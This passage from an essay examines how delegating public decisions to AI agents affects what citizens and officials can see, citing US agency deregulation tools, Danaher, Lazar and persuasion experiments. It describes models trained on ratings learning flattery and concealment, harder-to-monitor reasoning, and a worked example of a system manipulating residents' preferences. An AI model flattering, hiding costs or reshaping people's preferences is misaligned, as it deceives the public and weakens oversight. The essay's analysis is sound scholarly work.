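People notice some failures without being told, such as a junction that jams every morning. They will still notice these after delegation, but a capable system will presumably cause fewer jams, and more of the remaining problems will develop slowly, such as shops closing. The system could help people notice slow problems by tracking empty shops on each street, if the council asks it to. People also need a way to undo the failures they notice. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says that AI agents in government need human oversight and rollback controls.

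### Who saw the alternatives in US agencies

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation was planning to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. One employee concluded that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said getting a first draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes.

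Most of this was still a plan, although the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the plan, staff would proofread each proposed rule, the White House would review it, and the public could comment on it, but none of them would necessarily see an alternative. Someone who spends months writing a rule discards other versions along the way and can explain why. If they instead receive a finished draft after 20 minutes, they haven't made those choices, and there may be no rejected versions to ask about, because a language model can write a rule without comparing it with another.

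Officials who objected still did some good here, since ProPublica learned about the plan from department records and six staff members. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so fewer people are left to notice the next problem.

Elsewhere in the US government, AI has helped to choose which rules to abolish. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, prepared a presentation that *The Washington Post* later obtained. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the goal was to eliminate half of all federal regulations by the anniversary of Trump's inauguration. An AI tool would go through about 200,000 rules and find about 100,000 that should be deleted. This goal is close to a bare target, because it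 sets the number of rules to abolish before anyone has looked at what they do.

The tool had reportedly made "decisions" on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. According to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, the tool had also written all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Accounts differ on how much people were involved. PYMNTS describes a mainly automated process "with some staff feedback". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which welcomes deregulation, notes that the presentation repeatedly stresses the involvement of policy staff and attorneys. A housing official told the *Post* that the tool had made several errors, so at least one official checked its work. The White House said only that it was exploring "all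 options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*. None of these accounts shows how many of the tool's decisions led to a repeal.

The practice seems to be spreading. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents, and other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

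### When nobody sees the rejected options

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a government in which AI agents do most of the administrative work. Back-office agents would make decisions according to performance targets and "escalate only edge cases" to people. Agents in policy-making would test options and keep adjusting the rules. According to the paper, even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. A summary of a later edition, *Vision Paper*, gives the example of an agent told to approve 90 per cent of construction applications within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards.

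An agent that passes on only unusual cases saves officials a lot of time, but it hides any harm done in the ordinary ones. Suppose the permit agent handles 1,000 applications a year and passes 20 odd ones to a person. If each of the other 980 buildings takes a little daylight from a neighbour, officials would see none of those losses, and every case they did see would look like an exception. The agent would still be doing well against its target.

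John Danaher's objection to government by algorithm, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, also concerns what people can see. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in it can do. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and comprehend it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both.

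Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This is efficient, but unrelated products end up side by side and workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. The workers know what the arrangement is for, but Danaher thinks knowing the purpose isn't enough when a state coerces people. Citizens must also be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to this scrutiny: trade secrets and official secrecy, machine learning models whose outputs even their programmers can't fully explain, and the way each algorithm interacts with many others.

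Danaher's requirement differs from the pragmatist's. A resident could understand exactly how the commuting system sets the signals and still not know about a slower scheme that would have spared her street. She could also read a clear comparison of ten schemes without knowing how the system found them. The pragmatist mainly needs the comparison, which helps the case for delegation because publishing the likely effects of ten schemes is much easier than explaining a machine learning model.

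The comparison has to include real alternatives. A department that wants its favourite scheme approved can set it beside two terrible ones, and it could instruct a system to do the same. Residents would be harder to mislead if they could ask the system their own questions, such as which scheme saves the most time without adding traffic to any residential street. A human planning office might need weeks to answer each question, so here delegation could leave residents better informed than before. Missing feedback is probably the easiest of the three problems to fix, as long as the system's answers are honest and complete.

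### When the system leaves costs out

Anyone who carries messages between two parties can influence what each learns about the other. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that algorithms that connect people, such as search engines and social media feeds, shape the relations between them. He thinks this power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A system that carries information between the council and the street's residents has this kind of power.

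Filtering can begin with the instructions. *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes documents about SweetREX, a tool developed by an associate of Musk. According to the article, the tool's task is to find rules that impose costs on private enterprises, limit business innovation or use race-based classifications. None of these criteria covers what a rule protects people from. Even if the tool worked perfectly, its users could learn a great deal about the costs of regulations and very little about the harm that repealing them might do. People chose these criteria, and they could have given the same ones to a team of lawyers.

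Training can also produce filtering that nobody asked for. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for whatever earns a good rating, including flattery and hiding information. A council that trained its system on councillors' ratings of its reports might get reports that please the councillors. One safeguard is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

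Courts provide another check, because US judges ask whether an agency has connected its evidence and reasoning to its decision. One person quoted in Newhouse (2026) warns that showing this connection may be difficult with advanced AI systems, because anyone reviewing the result might not know what steps led to it. A court can still strike down a rule whose reasons don't make sense, but it is less clear what it could do about a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with the choice.

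Complaints are especially easy to filter if the same system chooses the policy and processes the public's response. The advocacy group Public Citizen says SweetREX could identify rules to eliminate, draft the proposals, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and then draft the final rules, with human approval at the agency's discretion. The administration reportedly planned to use it this way. A tool that overlooked a drawback when choosing a rule might also overlook the comments about it. *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* gives a similar example of a welfare system that uses its own earlier scores to decide who is eligible, and so learns from its own output instead of from what happens in the world.

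This could matter even if the system is better than officials on average. Suppose a complaint has to get past a clerk, a manager and a head of department, each of whom passes on 70 per cent of what arrives. Then 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of complaints reach the council. Suppose the system instead passes on every complaint that fits one of its categories, and an unusual grievance has a 60 per cent chance of fitting. More complaints now get through. But if 20 residents separately raise the same grievance, the chance that the officials lose all 20 is 0.657²⁰, or about 1 in 4,400, while the chance that the system does is 40 per cent, because either all 20 fit a category or none do.

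This assumes that the officials handle each letter independently. If the head of department has decided not to hear about noise, the human chain also loses all 20. Still, an easy precaution against a system with the wrong categories is to have a person read some unsorted complaints. If 40 complaints out of 10,000 mention that neighbours no longer stop to talk, someone who reads 500 at random has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

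### When the system changes what people want

Residents could receive a complete and accurate report and still have learned little about what their aim was worth, if the system had already changed their view of what counts as a cost. The model that Carroll and colleagues built for such cases differs from an assistance game, where the system can only learn what people want. At each step the world is in some state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and the chance of each new pair of states is

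T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

So one action can change both the street and how the resident judges it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if her cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal way of pursuing it influences them.

An AI system provably has an incentive to change a person's preferences under fairly weak conditions. Suppose the system can change her preferences permanently and tries to maximise her satisfaction as she feels it at each moment. If her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

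For example, suppose residents rate their street out of ten every month, and the best scheme by their present tastes would score 6. The system could instead run a campaign to persuade them that busy streets are lively. They resent it for four months and give scores of 2, but after that they give a noisier street 7. Over H months the totals are

without the campaign: 6H

with the campaign: 8 + 7(H − 4) = 7H − 20

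The campaign scores lower than the alternative over one year, 64 to 72, but higher over two years, 148 to 144. So if the council tells the system to keep residents as satisfied as possible for two years, the system will choose the campaign, even if nobody intends any manipulation.

Shortening the planning period does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts attention now but later makes people trust the site less. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. They also consider allowing only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. If some possible future residents love quiet and others love speed, nearly any road scheme fails this test.

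Reviews may not help much either. Carroll and colleagues note that when developers ask a person again what she wants, she may reaffirm preferences that the system gave her. A panel of residents won over by the system would probably vote to renew its authority. A better check, based on the definition of influence, is to compare how tastes develop in districts with and without the scheme. This won't show which change is an improvement, but it gives people something to debate.

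The argument so far is theoretical. A system that talks to residents has many more ways to influence them than one that only retimes traffic lights, which has few beyond the traffic itself. The best evidence on how well AI can persuade people comes from the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

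The human persuaders had strong incentives, and most had time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies themselves. Some came back for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
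|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

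The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So a council could make an assistant less persuasive by slowing it down and shortening its messages, but people felt they learned less from the limited version.

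True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false (a correlation of 0.05). Residents therefore can't count on spotting a bad account of the scheme's costs. Knowing about the issue gave people some protection, as AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

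Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later and 2,782 rated the policies once more. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This may not matter to someone who wants to win next week's vote, but the results are weak evidence for any lasting change in what people value. The experiments also measured support for particular policies, not how people rank their aims, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. On the other hand, each conversation was brief, whereas a resident might talk to the city's assistant every week. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

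### Losing practice in choosing aims

An AI system might leave citizens worse at judging aims even if it hides nothing and persuades nobody. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, sets aside the usual complaints about errors and bias by imagining an AI that carries out any task flawlessly once people have given it a goal. People still have to choose the goal, and Yao argues that they learn to do so by practising. A city, for example, has to decide whether it wants smooth traffic, safe pedestrians, lower emissions or neighbourhoods that stay as they are. If a system keeps presenting citizens with goals that are already ranked and ready to carry out, they may lose the habit of asking what else they could pursue.

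Yao calls the wider danger "capacity dissolution". It is easy to miss because its first signs, such as faster decisions and better-written plans, look like improvements. Each successful delegation removes a chance to learn how to supervise the next one, and nobody notices the loss until they need to challenge or repair something.

The argument is conceptual, and Yao offers no measurements. It also seems to apply much more to planners and councillors, who have a lot of practice to lose, than to most residents, who have never compared two road schemes in detail. Residents depend on those planners and councillors to notice a badly chosen target. Yao accepts that societies rely on specialists, but wants the ability to question goals to be spread among officials, professionals and the people a decision affects.

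The remedy is to keep the useful effort and drop the rest. Yao separates useful effort from effort that merely keeps people out. Useful effort includes stating a goal before a system starts optimising and comparing alternatives before accepting a recommendation. The other kind includes needless paperwork and appeals nobody can follow, and AI could remove much of it. A resident who never had time to fill in the consultation form might describe her street to an assistant in two minutes, and so get more practice than before.

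### Compared with the administration we have

Human planners often fail to see every option or speak up, though much of the case against delegation compares an AI system with a conscientious planner who does both. They may work on one scheme because they lack time for more, and may keep quiet because their manager has promised it to a minister. The Transportation Department's staff would talk to ProPublica only anonymously. Ministries also choose what to publish. The presenter at the Transportation Department dismissed most of the preambles to its rules, where agencies explain themselves, as "word salad". If he was even partly right, published accounts were a poor source of feedback long before Gemini.

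Bargaining also leaves out people who aren't represented in it, such as the residents of one quiet street. Complaints depend on who has the time and confidence to write, and on whom officials take seriously. Despite his worries, Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that algorithms could treat minorities more fairly by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce those biases.

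AI could also do things that no department has the staff for. It could estimate the effect of every scheme on every street, including noise, walking times and trade in the shops, and value each effect using residents' stated trade-offs. It could interview 10,000 residents about what has changed since the road reopened and follow up unexpected answers. Ilves and colleagues imagine a service that detects when someone is struggling with a benefit application and offers a call. A similar service could detect that people on one street have stopped using their front gardens and ask them why. This would raise privacy concerns, but it might reveal the lost conversations years before a petition would.

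AI's skill at persuasion could also help citizens learn. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, so conversations with it could leave citizens better informed, provided the information is accurate and people can absorb it. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. A resident who asks a good system why her bus stop was removed may get a fuller answer than officials have given her.

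Supporters of delegation make the opposite mistake when they compare today's bureaucracy with agents that mostly don't exist yet. Ilves and colleagues make this comparison in their long account of how government fails now, much of which is probably right.

A fair test would give a department and an AI system the same aim, budget and duty to publish rejected options. After a year, researchers could ask residents what drawbacks each scheme had for them and whether they knew of a realistic alternative. They could then check how many of those drawbacks the department and the AI system had each reported in advance. The test would have to use the department as it is, with its backlog and nervous managers, and run the AI system as a busy council would. Nobody seems to have done this, so claims that delegation informs citizens better or worse than existing government are still largely guesses.

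The comparison also depends on what happens to the officials. A city that gives its planners an AI system could have both the planners' objections and the system's thousand schemes. The academics and researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought AI could be useful to rule writers as a kind of research assistant, with plenty of supervision. But much of the appeal of delegation is that it saves money, and a city saves the most by laying off planners. The remaining staff might then have no time to read the system's list of rejected schemes, however good it is.
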